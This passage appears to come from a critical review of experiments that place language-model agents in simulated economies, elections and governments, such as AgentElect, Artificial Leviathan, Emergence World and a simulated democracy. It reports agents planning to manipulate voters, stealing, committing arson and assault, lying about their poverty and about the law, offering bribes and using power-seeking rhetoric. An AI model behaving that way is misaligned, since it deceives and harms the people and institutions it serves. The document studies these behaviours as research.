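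People's votes can also differ from what they call fair. Czarnik, in *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest* (2006), paid 72 students to decode one, two or four sheets of text. Before they knew how many sheets they would get, most said that pay should be exactly proportional to the work. Czarnik then paired students with unequal earnings. Each named a tax rate, and the program applied the average.

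In games with their first partner, high earners named average tax rates of 1% to 5%, while low earners named 41% to 79%. Low earners voted for substantial taxes even when the system wasted 95% of what it took from their partner. Czarnik identified 29 games in which a low earner could have left its partner a fair income, by its own earlier standard, without giving up any of its own fair share. In 23 of them, the low earner's choices would have pushed the partner below that standard.

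Once people know their own place in the income distribution, they vote roughly as selfishly as the theory assumes. The two workers in the LLM Economist who kept electing each other seem to do the same, but their personas already included opinions about tax, whereas people in the laboratory had their own. Agranov and Palfrey's game would be a better test for models, because the experimenter can assign productivities without assigning opinions and can calculate each player's best tax rate in advance. Placing agents in Durante and colleagues' three positions could then show whether an agent's idea of a fair tax changes when it learns its own income.

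Models may not respond as people do. Bin Tareaf also tested the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how much to give another, and none of the twelve models gave amounts that matched the human benchmark.

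## Elected leaders and sovereigns

Workers in the LLM Economist elected a planner that could change everyone's taxes, and the program collected whatever the planner set. The elected leaders in AgentElect, a version of the GovSim fishery, can't limit anyone's catch or fine anyone. They can only propose a plan, report on the month's fishing and open the discussion. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) uses AgentElect to test whether a leader with only these powers helps. At the other extreme, agents in a 2024 simulation submitted permanently to whoever kept robbing them, until one agent ruled all the others.

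### Leaders who can only persuade

The standard AgentElect group has four candidates and four voters, all of whom fish. The voters are the ordinary fishermen of GovSim. Each candidate has a personality based on social value orientation, a psychological measure of how much people value others' results compared with their own. An altruistic candidate will give up its own income to help others. A prosocial one wants everyone to do well, including itself. An individualistic one cares only about its own income, and a competitive one also wants to earn more than everyone else.

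"Balanced" groups have one candidate of each type. The other two mixes lean towards altruism (an altruist, two prosocials and an individualist) or competition (a prosocial, two individualists and a competitor). Each month then runs as follows:

1. Each candidate writes an agenda that sets out its principles, its catch quotas and how it would enforce them.
2. The voters read the agendas in random order and vote. The candidate with the most votes wins.
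3. All eight agents see the winning agenda and privately decide how much to catch.
4. The winner alone sees what each agent caught and how much fish is left, and writes a report for the group.
5. The group discusses the situation, and the agents note what to remember.

A run ends after six months, or earlier if the lake drops below 5 tons. Faulkner and colleagues ran every version twice, once telling the agents to be honest and explain their reasoning, and once letting them conceal their reasoning or manipulate what they said in public.

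The lake holds up to 100 tons, as in GovSim, but the fish no longer simply double. The program multiplies the remaining stock by a random factor between 1 and 3, which averages 2. Suppose $k$ agents each take $\psi$ tons from a stock of $S$, and the rest grows by a factor of $\rho$. The lake refills to its capacity $M$ if $\rho(S - k\psi) = M$, so the most each agent can take is

$$\psi = \frac{S\rho - M}{k\rho}$$

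With eight agents, a full lake and a factor of 2, this gives $(200 - 100)/16 = 6.25$ tons each, or 50 tons in total.

That limit is only safe in an average month. If the group catches 50 tons from a full lake and the factor is 1, the lake stays at 50 tons. If the factor is 3, the lake refills to 100 and the extra growth is lost, so good months don't make up for bad ones. The next month starts with 87.5 tons on average, so a careful group should take somewhat less than 6.25 tons each.

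### What groups gained

Faulkner and colleagues compared groups that elected leaders with groups that had one leader of a fixed type for the whole run and groups that had neither a leader nor candidates. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in groups of eight, and GPT-4.1 in groups of 20 as well. They ran each version ten times, for a total of 240 runs with elections, 320 with a fixed leader and 80 without a leader.

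In the reported results, elections raised welfare, measured as the group's total catch, by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with having no leader. Compared with fixed leaders, the gains were 16.7% and 35.5%.

The published averages for each setting imply smaller gains. Averaged over the eight settings, groups with elections caught 43% more than leaderless groups and lasted 58% longer. Compared with groups with fixed leaders, they caught 14% more and lasted 29% longer. Averaging the percentage gains from each setting instead gives 45% for catch and 122% for survival time over leaderless groups, so the survival figure may have been calculated this way. If so, it depends heavily on the groups of 20. Without a leader, those groups emptied the lake in the first month of every run, so lasting three months counts as a gain of 200%.

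The table shows average results for elections, for a fixed prosocial leader and for no leader.

| Setting | Catch in tons: elected | Prosocial | None | Months survived: elected | Prosocial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, honest | 178.6 | 220.6 | 118.1 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, may deceive | 167.5 | 197.0 | 117.5 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1, honest | 178.1 | 173.1 | 152.8 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
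| GPT-4.1, may deceive | 133.2 | 165.7 | 127.0 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1, 20 agents, honest | 161.4 | 172.9 | 100.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 20 agents, may deceive | 134.4 | 135.0 | 100.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, honest | 213.1 | 224.4 | 114.2 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, may deceive | 205.9 | 211.3 | 128.9 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

A low total catch can mean that a group either emptied the lake early or fished too cautiously. A group that empties the full lake in the first month catches 100 tons. GPT-4.1 groups with a fixed altruistic leader and permission to deceive lasted six months in every run but caught only 103 tons. Sustainable fishing would bring in 300 tons in six months if the lake doubled every month.

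Leaders seem to have helped GPT-4o and Gemini in different ways. GPT-4o groups without a leader soon exhausted the lake, and those with elections lasted more than twice as long. Gemini groups without a leader rarely exhausted it, but they caught only about 2.4 tons per agent per month when told to be honest and 3.1 when allowed to deceive. With elections, they lasted about as long and caught much more. An agenda that tells everyone how much to catch could produce both the longer survival and the larger catches.

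### How much comes from the vote?

Leaderless groups had neither a vote nor an agenda, so their agents chose their first catch before anyone had said anything. Groups with elections had already read a plan, and several of the published agendas suggest a limit of 40 tons, or 5 tons each. A stated limit alone helped groups in GovSim, and the same effect could explain much of the gain in groups with elections, especially those of 20 agents, since leaderless groups of that size never got past the first harvest.

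The members also differed, because half the agents in the groups of eight with elections had one of the four personalities. In balanced GPT-4o groups with honest instructions, the altruistic and prosocial candidates each took about 4.7 tons a month, the individualistic one 7.3 and the competitive one 11.5. Together they took about 28 tons, slightly more than the 25 they would have taken if all eight agents had shared 50 tons equally. In the altruistic mix, the four candidates took about 17 tons. Those groups lasted 5.6 months on average, compared with 3.9 for the balanced groups, so survival may depend on the members as well as the leader.

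Fixed leaders are a closer comparison for elected leaders because both write agendas. Groups with a fixed prosocial leader lasted longer than groups with elections in all eight settings and caught more in seven. The difference in catch was largest for GPT-4o with honest instructions, at 220.6 tons with a fixed leader and 178.6 with elections. Across all settings, the average catch was 188 tons with a fixed leader and 172 with elections.

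Elections beat fixed leaders overall mostly because the fixed-leader average covers all four types of leader, including competitive ones. Under a fixed competitive leader, groups almost always emptied the lake in the first month. Without those groups, the advantage of elections in total catch shrinks from 14% to about 3%. Elections did roughly as well as a procedure that reliably avoids the worst candidate and otherwise picks at random. This is still useful because a group may not know in advance what its candidates are like, as Faulkner and colleagues also point out.

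Elections may help a little more than these figures suggest, because a group that votes against a competitive candidate still shares the lake with that candidate, while a group with a fixed prosocial leader has no such member. It's also unclear whether the fixed-leader groups never voted. In the published memories from one of these runs, one agent's memory includes "I voted for Julia", the name of its fixed leader, so the program may have held an election with one candidate.

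The researchers could isolate the effect of voting by keeping the same eight agents and agendas and picking the winner by lottery, but they don't report doing this.

### Candidates who announce their selfishness

In balanced groups, prosocial and altruistic candidates dominated the elections, while competitive ones often received no votes. Gemini was a partial exception, since its individualistic candidates did well in some versions, particularly when deception was allowed. A candidate's share of the vote correlated strongly with the lake's survival ($r \approx 0.85$), which Faulkner and colleagues take as a sign of rational voting.

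But the choice was often very easy. Candidates were prompted to keep their personality secret, but the selfish ones revealed it in their agendas. One individualist promised to "create divisions among the other fishermen". A competitive candidate with permission to deceive proposed quotas that "appear fair but ultimately allow me to maximize my own catch". Voters who reject such candidates can evidently recognise a selfish agenda, but they might not recognise a selfish candidate whose agenda is public-spirited.

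Winning an election gave a leader little control over the other agents. In one GPT-4o discussion, an elected altruist proposed a limit of 4.1 tons each. An individualist that had caught 20 tons the month before asked for 6, and several agents repeated its suggestion almost word for word. The leader raised its proposal to 5 tons and then to 5.5. Many agendas also included fines or suspensions, but leaders had no way to impose them in the simulation. In another discussion, an individualist said it would keep doing the best it could for itself until the quotas were enforceable.

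Faulkner and colleagues conclude that losing candidates remain influential. They measured influence by counting how often agents mentioned one another by name or chose one another to speak next, and found no significant difference between competitive and prosocial candidates in balanced groups. However, agents also mention one another when criticising over-fishing, so this measure can't distinguish influence from notoriety.

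The leader controls what the others learn about the catches, at least until the figures are released in later months. One competitive leader reported that 56 tons were left after the members had tried to take 144 tons from a lake of 100. Faulkner and colleagues treat this as an attempt to mislead the group. The error could also be bad arithmetic, since the leader listed every catch accurately but doubled the fish stock before subtracting the catch.

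Allowing agents to deceive reduced the catch much more for some models than for others. In eight-agent groups with elections, GPT-4.1's total catch fell from 178 tons to 133, while Gemini's fell only from 213 to 206.

Catches were also less equal with elections than with a fixed prosocial leader. On an index where 1 means perfect equality, GPT-4o groups with honest instructions scored 0.79 with elections and 0.97 with the fixed leader. Compared with having no leader, elections made catches more equal for GPT-4o and Gemini but less equal for GPT-4.1. Some inequality is inevitable when the prompts tell one candidate to sacrifice its income and another to earn more than everyone else.

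The preference for kind leaders may not extend to other games. Faulkner and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of a Mars colony in which agents with less altruistic personalities made better leaders, possibly because they were better at pressuring others to contribute to the colony's upkeep.

### Submitting to a ruler

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government would live in a "war of all against all", and that to escape it they would hand their authority to a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this process in *Artificial Leviathan* with nine agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model is now several generations old, and the experiment is mainly of interest as an early attempt to have language-model agents form a government.

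Each agent starts with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and eats 1 unit of food a day. Once a day it can farm, offer a trade, rob another agent or give something away. The victim of a robbery can resist or concede. If agent $A$ robs agent $B$ and $B$ resists, $A$ wins with probability

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their strengths. These vary so little that strength hardly matters. The standard deviation is 0.2, and an agent that is stronger by twice that amount still wins only about 60% of fights. Whoever ends up in charge is therefore likely to owe it more to luck than to strength.

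An agent that concedes permanently becomes the robber's subordinate. It can no longer resist or act against its superior, which may take any of its food or land and is supposed to protect it from others. If the superior later concedes to another agent, all its subordinates also become subordinates of that agent.

In all four runs with the standard settings, the agents ended up under one ruler. In the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail, this took 21 days, and robberies at first made up more than 60% of all actions. The table gives averages for 85 runs, including those with altered settings.

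| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robberies | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Trades accepted | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Dai and colleagues see a close match with Hobbes's theory, but much of the match follows from the rules. Each concession by an independent agent leaves one fewer of them, and subordinates can never break away. Eight concessions leave a single ruler, so the group will eventually have one as long as agents concede now and then. The rules also largely explain the fall in resistance, because subordinates aren't allowed to resist their ruler and no outsiders are left to fight.

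Trade grew even though the agents accepted a slightly smaller share of offers, about a third before there was a single ruler and 30% afterwards.

Scarcity is an unlikely cause of the early violence. A day's farming produces food equal to the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. An agent with 10 units of land therefore produces 5 units of food a day on average, five times what it eats, and produces less than it eats only one day in ten. The prompts are a likelier cause. Agents were told that no ethical considerations restrained them, that farming wouldn't improve their social position, and that successful robbery often would. Dai and colleagues attribute the complete absence of gifts to the agents following instructions to be selfish, and the same explanation could apply to the robberies.

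The prompts also largely determined when agents gave in. An agent facing a robber it had never lost to was told that it wouldn't want to concede, and that conceding made sense only after many defeats by the same robber. Agents therefore had to remember their defeats, and they normally remembered the last 30 events that involved them. When Dai and colleagues cut this to one event, the agents took more than 90 days on average to come under a single ruler, and the paper also describes a failure to do so at all. Wiping an agent's memory whenever it became a superior or a subordinate lengthened the process from 21 days to 36.

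Another setting, called top-p, controls how far the model can stray from its most likely words. At 0.5, which makes replies more predictable, the agents only robbed and resisted. Close to 1, some of them chose actions that didn't exist, such as "party". Dai and colleagues had written the prompts so that the most likely reply would also be the most rational. If they succeeded, the more rational agents were worse at making peace, which weakens a comparison with Hobbes, who thought that reason leads people out of war.

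The result changed little when Dai and colleagues altered the agents' average aggressiveness or greed, or used 5 or 15 agents instead of 9. They regard this as evidence that the result is robust. But each altered setting had only three runs, and the greed scores may have conveyed little to the model. According to the prompt, the scores ranged from 1.1 to 1.6, but the program drew them from such a wide distribution that only about 4% would fall in that range.

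### How people choose and use leaders

A ruler who can bind everyone may still choose badly. Most of the dictators in Rehm's fishery failed to save their groups, although the program carried out every law they made. People have done much better with elected leaders who had this power. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods* (Hamman, Weber and Woon, 2011), groups of nine elected a member to decide how much each of them contributed to a public good.

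Everyone had 100 tokens per round, and each contributed token returned 0.15 tokens to every member. Participants first played five rounds in which they chose their own contributions. At least 15 more rounds followed, and some groups elected an "allocator" before each one. They voted after seeing each member's average contribution in the first five rounds. The allocator could set a different contribution for each person, and nobody could refuse.

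An allocator has strong reasons to abuse this power:

| What the allocator imposes | Those who keep their tokens earn | Those who contribute earn |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 100 | – |
| Everyone contributes | – | 135 |
| Everyone except the allocator contributes | 220 | 120 |
| A minority of four contributes | 160 | 60 |

If a group plays only once and everyone is selfish, all members vote for themselves, and the winner makes the other eight contribute. The arrangement in the last row is a greater danger over many rounds, because the five who keep their tokens are a majority and can re-elect the allocator every time.

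In practice, groups came very close to full contributions. They tended to elect the people who had contributed the most when contributions were voluntary. Allocators who made the others contribute everything and gave nothing themselves almost always lost the next election, even though the others still earned more than they would have if nobody had contributed. In some groups, though, a majority exploited the rest.

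Both people and language-model agents mostly elected public-spirited leaders, but on different evidence. People could see what candidates had done when cooperation cost them money, while AgentElect's voters had only the candidates' agendas to rely on in the first election. One generous allocator is enough to make all nine people contribute, whereas an AgentElect leader needs the other seven agents to follow its advice. This difference in the leaders' power could explain why people gained nearly as much as they could from electing a leader, while the agents gained less.

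Hamman and colleagues also tested whether people would give up their freedom to decide, which is closer to Hobbes's question. In a second experiment, each person chose every round whether to come under an elected allocator. When participants couldn't talk beforehand, few agreed, and contributions fell towards zero. When they could talk, half the groups chose to have an allocator and kept contributions close to the maximum. Talking without the option of an allocator raised contributions at first but was much less effective at sustaining them.

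People who were doing badly without a central authority thus accepted one only when they could agree on it together, and they could choose again every round. The agents in Artificial Leviathan had no way to agree jointly. They submitted one at a time, after losing fights, and could never withdraw their submission.

Voting may also help in ways other than picking the best leader. Grossman and Baldassarri (2012), in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, studied 1,541 Ugandan farmers from 50 communities and found that they cooperated more when a group member had the power to punish. According to The Living Library's *NSF-funded Research on Elections and Cooperation*, the farmers cooperated significantly more in the public goods game when they had elected the person with that power.

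Washington Monthly's *How Politics Can Make People Cooperate* (2013) quotes Grossman and Baldassarri explaining that elections helped even when leaders could not be re-elected and voters knew very little about the candidates. Leaders therefore couldn't have been behaving well to stay in office, and voters would have struggled to pick the most capable person. They suggest that taking part in the decision makes people more public-spirited. This fits Dal Bó and colleagues' finding that people who favored a fine cooperated more when their group had voted it in. AgentElect can't show whether models respond this way, because its voters read detailed agendas and its leaders face a new election every month.

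The farmers also cooperated more in their real organisations when they saw the leadership as legitimate. This is weaker evidence for elections than the game, because running an organisation well may both make a leader seem more legitimate and increase cooperation.

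## Evasion and capture

Evasion is breaking or sidestepping a rule in force, for example by exceeding a catch limit or keeping goods owed in tax. Capture occurs when an office-holder or a majority uses an institution's powers for its own gain at the others' expense. In Hamman and colleagues' experiment, for example, an elected allocator who made everyone else contribute and kept its own tokens broke no rule, because its powers included doing so. Giving an official stronger powers to punish may reduce evasion, but it also gives the official more power to abuse.

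### How researchers count them

Evasion is fairly easy to count when the program records every action. Researchers can compare the tax that agents paid with the tax they owed, or count how often agents used a command for stealing. Capture is harder to measure, because researchers also need to know what the office-holder or majority would have received without its power. Zhang and Shang could estimate this, since some of their elected leaders controlled the energy puzzles and others had only the title. Karten and colleagues had no such comparison for the two workers who kept electing each other to set taxes. In AgentElect, groups under a fixed competitive leader nearly always emptied the lake, but this was bad leadership rather than capture, because the leader had no special power to take fish.

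Votes can also reveal rules that favor the agents who wrote them. Rehm's agents usually supported the removal laws they had written when the ballot named only other agents, but rarely when they were named themselves.

Three studies measure misconduct more broadly, each in a different unit. *Emergence World* counts forbidden acts, in total and as a share of everything the agents did. Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, count the share of runs in which a judge flagged at least one passage of the transcript. Srinivasan and Patapati (2025), in *Democracy-in-Silico*, count phrases that suggest a wish to keep power.

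An average of these rates would be meaningless. Suppose each passage in a transcript has an independent 1% chance of containing misconduct. For a transcript of 156 passages, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.99^{156} \approx 0.79$$

One study could therefore report a rate of 1% and another a rate of 79% for exactly the same behavior.

Agents' opportunities to break rules also differ. A low violation rate in Rehm's fishery, where the program applies every law, would be no evidence of how the same agents would behave in a town where they could steal.

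### A town where agents can steal

In 2026, the company Emergence AI put ten agents in a simulated town and ran it continuously for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 commands, for actions such as visiting the library, publishing a blog post, paying another agent or voting. Each agent began with 3 credits. It needed credits to recharge its energy, and it died if its energy reached zero. Agents could earn credits by presenting their achievements and winning the others' votes.

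Four of the towns each ran on a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. A fifth used all four models. The researchers ran each version several times and report that the broad pattern held, but they publish figures for only one run of each.

The starting constitution has five articles, which allow amendments, require agents to take part in votes, tie an agent's standing to measurable output, hold agents responsible for their past actions even if they change identity, and set up the credit economy. One article makes silence a violation of civic duty, but the next permits silence.

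None of the five articles bans theft, violence or arson. The prompt calls theft and violence illegal or criminal where it introduces them, and the description of the arson command calls arson criminal. No ban on deception or hoarding appears in the articles, the prompt's warnings or the descriptions of the criminal commands, although the researchers write that the rules also prohibited both. In their scoring, they treated deception as breaking no explicit rule.

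An amendment needs votes from 70% of all agents, and the proposer's vote counts automatically. With ten agents alive, a proposal passes once six others support it. A separate language model, the town hall administrator, carries out the result, which can include removing an agent. None of the ten agents holds an office, so they could capture the institution only by winning votes.

The table gives the crime totals from the developer's web account of *Emergence World* and the remaining figures from the paper.

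| Town | Crimes | Crimes as a share of actions | Agents alive at the end | Articles added | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 0% | 10 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini | 683 | 5.3% | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok | 183 | 4.6% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | 3 | 15 | 12 |

Gemini's total is much higher than Grok's, but the Grok agents were all dead within about four days. Both towns had about 4.6 crimes per agent per day if we ignore deaths along the way. GPT-5-mini's agents committed few crimes, but they did very little of anything else either, including what they needed to do to survive. They all died within seven days and never cast a vote.

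The crime count for the mixed town depends on the source. The web account gives 352 crimes, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. A language model that classified every logged action found 600 violations, partly because it counted failed attempts and agents' later mentions of the same act. The paper's breakdown also lists 28 arsons by one agent, Flora, but its description of the same run gives 56. These errors are probably too small to explain the large differences between models, but the exact rates may be wrong.

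### Did the prompt invite the crimes?

Every agent's prompt includes a command for stealing credits and a warning that theft is "not recommended, is illegal, risky" and may damage relationships if the agent gets caught. The command takes all of the victim's credits, up to 10, and the thief then runs home automatically. The victim and any witnesses know who did it, but the published rules include no automatic fine. An agent short of energy therefore has a reason to steal, unless it expects the others to retaliate.

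Describing theft this way must inflate the count compared with a town where agents would have to come up with the idea of stealing on their own. But only 24 of the 237 violations in the mixed town were thefts. Another 55 were arson, and the remaining 158 were mostly or entirely violence, with at least one act of intimidation.

The prompt encourages violence more directly than theft. Each agent has a need called influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to replenish it, before adding that physical violence is criminal. The description of the arson command reserves it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which a model could read as a role to play. Some job descriptions also encourage aggression. The intelligence specialist is told to "take what you can", and the conflict mediator is told to use physical confrontations to create real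 stakes.

These instructions can't explain the differences between the single-model towns, because the agents in all of them read the same text. Claude agents committed no crimes in 15 days under a prompt that offered them theft, assault and arson. A violent job description didn't always lead to violence either. Among the Gemini agents in the mixed town, the conflict mediator committed three violations, while the resource strategist and the behavior analyst committed 216 between them.

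The results are decent evidence that these models respond differently to the same temptation, but they don't reliably show how often any of them would commit crimes in other settings. The researchers could measure the effect of the wording by deleting the line about theft from the prompt while keeping the command. They could also add an automatic fine to test whether agents stole because theft went unpunished.

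### Rules and retaliation

The Claude agents made the most laws, although they had no crimes to respond to. On the first day they passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactive agents and a requirement that public research claims be testable. Flora proposed the tax. Its assigned job was to push for taxes and penalties and to make doing nothing expensive.

Adding an article to the constitution doesn't show that agents obeyed it. Although the study otherwise logged every action, none of its eleven measures covers whether agents paid the taxes they voted for or how often a group punished an offender.

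The researchers call the Claude town's voting a rubber stamp because 98% of votes were in favor. The voting rule probably inflated that figure. Proposals passed automatically on the sixth vote in favor, and the 58 proposals received an average of 5.7 votes each, so an opponent who arrived late may have found the vote already closed. Agents could still have voted no before then, but almost none did.

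The Grok town never added an article to its constitution, but Flora still used the language of law to justify theft. It told the mediator, Anchor, that "tax evaders pay first", and stole Anchor's credits five minutes later. Anchor immediately called Flora a thief, demanded double the credits back and threatened to put a bounty on it. Punching, threats and theft continued until the whole population was dead.

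The Gemini agents added 12 articles, but crimes kept rising until the end of the run. The result was similar under other constitutions that had no one to carry out their penalties.

The mixed town had the clearest case of an agent punishing an offender. Flora, which ran on Gemini in this town, twice burned the home of Kade, an agent running on Claude. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. These were the only violations by either Claude agent in more than 8,000 actions.

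The researchers interpret this as "normative drift", in which agents pick up the norms of those around them. Peer punishment would explain the episode equally well. Kade targeted only the agent that had burned its home, and the town's laws had failed to stop that agent. An agent that had picked up a norm of stealing would presumably have stolen from others too. Three actions by one agent are too little evidence to decide between the two explanations.

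The evidence for drift towards better behavior is also weak. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one, which the researchers credit to the restraining influence of their neighbors. But the only Grok agents in the mixed town were the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. The 4.6% covers all ten jobs, including the mediator and the resource strategist, who were involved in much of the early violence the researchers describe. A fair comparison would use the same three jobs in both towns.

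Removal was the town's heaviest penalty, but the 70% voting threshold made it hard to use. With ten agents alive, four could block a removal by opposing it or not voting, so the accused could come close to having a veto. Mira, the behavior analyst, had committed 102 of the mixed town's 237 violations, and it cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Verdict reports that Mira also voted to remove its partner.

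Crimes in the mixed town eventually levelled off, which the researchers suggest could reflect growing restraint. A simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents had died. Since two agents had committed 91% of the violations, the death of either one would have made crimes level off.

### False poverty and bought votes

The most law-abiding town had the most confirmed lies. Typically, a Claude agent told several others that it had no credits and would soon shut down, and asked each for one, when it still had credits. The researchers used credit records to confirm that 18 such claims were false. They set aside another 11 flagged actions in which agents had spread false claims as part of declared experiments.

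These figures count messages, so one lie told to five agents counts five times. The 29 flagged actions came from about six episodes. The Claude agents had far more time to lie than the Grok agents, whose four confirmed deceptions came in about four days. The rate was around one a day in both towns.

The researchers checked every flagged deception against the simulation's records, which makes this part of the study more reliable than most automated scoring. They confirmed only 12 of the 28 deceptions their classifier had flagged in the mixed town. Some of the errors were serious, because the classifier labeled true accusations of theft and arson as fabrications and could therefore count agents that reported a crime as liars.

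The same checks show that most attempts at capture failed. Grok agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered five bribes. Across all five towns, the researchers confirmed only two cases of vote-buying, and in one of them the seller returned the credits and publicly rejected the deal. No bribe achieved its purpose, because the payment never arrived, the agent voted the other way, or somebody returned the money. The agents were evidently willing to propose corrupt deals but bad at completing them, at least when two agents had to keep their word.

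Some agents also lied about the law. Flora announced in the mixed town that "Article 15 is ACTIVE" when the town had rejected it. In another case, an agent that had voted on a proposal claimed, 37 hours after its rejection, that it had passed. Agents could look up proposals, so such claims would fool only those that didn't check. Any institution whose members learn the rules from one another is vulnerable to such false claims.

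### Simulated governments

Vedanta and Kumaraguru looked for capture in governments where agents hold the offices. Each agent plays an institution, such as a treasury, a central bank or a parliament, with its own goals and powers. The agents describe their actions in writing, and another language model, the game master, decides what happens.

The researchers compared three types of government, which they stress are not models of real countries:

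- The "communist" version has 21 agents, a concentrated executive and central planning.
- The "socialist" version has 23, with an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a mixed economy.
- The "federal" version has 28, with separate branches of government, an audit office and a market economy.

Gemini 3 Flash, acting as an independent judge, scored 28,112 transcript segments for abuse of entrusted power, private benefit, concealment and institutional harm, and assigned each segment to one of 14 categories of corruption if any applied. A run counts as a governance failure if at least one segment passes the judge's thresholds for seriousness and confidence. It counts as core corruption if such a segment also falls into one of eight categories, including bribery, theft and favoritism.

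The first number in each table cell is the percentage of runs with any governance failure, and the second is the percentage with core corruption. Each cell covers 10 runs, except for GPT-5-mini, which had 8 under the communist version and 12 under the federal one.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5 / 75.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 75.0 / 41.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 40.0 / 10.0 | 10.0 / 0.0 | 80.0 / 60.0 |
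| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 100 / 70.0 | 70.0 / 50.0 | 90.0 / 60.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 100 / 90.0 | 100 / 80.0 | 90.0 / 70.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100 / 100 | 100 / 80.0 | 100 / 100 |
| Average | 87.9 / 74.2 | 68.3 / 56.7 | 89.2 / 71.9 |

#### Does structure matter more than the model?

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the model, except for models that fail in almost every run whatever the structure. Their clearest example of such a model is the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

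The table supports this claim for GPT-5-mini and Claude but not for the wider set of models. For those two, average core corruption ranges from 15% to 51% across the three governments and from 23% to 49% across the models. If we leave out only the saturated 4-billion-parameter model, it ranges from 48% to 69% across governments and from 23% to 93% across models. So whether structure matters more than the choice of model depends on how many of the Qwen models count as saturated.

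The explanation for saturation is also doubtful. Vedanta and Kumaraguru suggest that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm the effect of structure. But the two Qwen models that fail most often are small, and the far more capable Claude 4.5 Sonnet has the lowest failure rates. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model is also slightly worse than the 9-billion one. Small models may fail so often because they lose track of their roles or write melodramatic stories, which would be a lack of capability.

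Many of the individual differences are uncertain. Claude had core corruption in six of ten federal runs and none of ten socialist ones (exact test, $p \approx 0.01$). GPT-5-mini had it in six of eight communist runs and three of ten socialist ones ($p \approx 0.15$). Neither p-value is corrected for the number of possible comparisons in the table.

It is also unclear which feature of the socialist version helps. The researchers credit distributed authority and collective oversight, but the federal version, which has a legislature, an audit office and courts, did no better on average than the communist one. The three versions also differ in the number of agents, their jobs and the economy, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of oversight. Keeping the same agents and removing only the audit office, for example, would be a more direct test.

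Vedanta and Kumaraguru checked whether the political labels drove the results. They saw broadly the same failures when they removed the words "communist", "socialist" and "us_federal" for GPT-5-mini, and also in a simulated stock market. But if agents were still called Gosplan or the Politburo, a model could recognise a planned economy from those names.

The paper also states that light safeguards reduce risk in some settings. One is a short charter that reads, "No bribes. Disclose conflicts. Cite rules. No collusion." But the paper gives no results for the charter, and its table of planned tests marks it as not run.

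#### How reliable is the judge?

At least three people independently rated each of 200 randomly chosen segments. Their ratings agreed reasonably well (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). The majority of raters agreed with 82% of the judge's flags, and the judge flagged 74% of the segments that the raters considered corrupt. Vedanta and Kumaraguru infer that their reported rates are slightly too low.

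That holds for segments but not necessarily for runs, and the published rates are all for runs. If all the segments come from the 180 runs in the table, each run has about 156 of them. One false alarm makes the whole run count as a failure, so about 14% of clean runs would fail at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, and 79% would fail at one in a hundred. The thresholds for seriousness and confidence should make false alarms rarer than in the validation test, but 200 segments are too few to measure such small rates. Having people read some complete runs would test the rates the study reports.

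A larger problem is that some of the judge's examples of corruption don't describe an agent abusing its own office. One example of bribery involves "black market fuel syndicates" that bribe transport officers and divert shipments. An example of collusion is only increased communication among companies that suggests coordination. If a simulated police ministry reports a smuggling ring, the judge could count this as a governance failure even though the ministry is doing its job. The classifier in *Emergence World* made a similar mistake with honest accusations, which the researchers could correct because they had records of what each agent had done.

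The rates may therefore partly measure how readily a model tells stories about corruption when it writes about a particular kind of government, rather than how often it would take a bribe.

### Politicians with scripted flaws

Srinivasan and Patapati tested whether better institutions make agents less inclined to seek power. Their simulated democracy has ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. It runs for ten legislative sessions, with a 40% budget shortfall in the fourth and a water shortage in the ninth. DeepSeek-R1 plays the politicians and citizens, and GPT-4o plays the mediator.

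The measure is a Power-Preservation Index. A program scans speeches, bills and media reports for phrases that suggest, among other things, manipulating rules, suppressing the opposition, bypassing the legislature or abusing emergency powers. It weights each phrase by severity and combines the results into a score.

With few constitutional limits and free debate, the average score was 1.85. Adding a charter of principles to the politicians' prompts reduced it to 0.92, and adding a mediator that summarised the arguments and proposed compromises reduced it further, to 0.45. The number of policies that passed rose from two to six with the charter, and to nine with the mediator.

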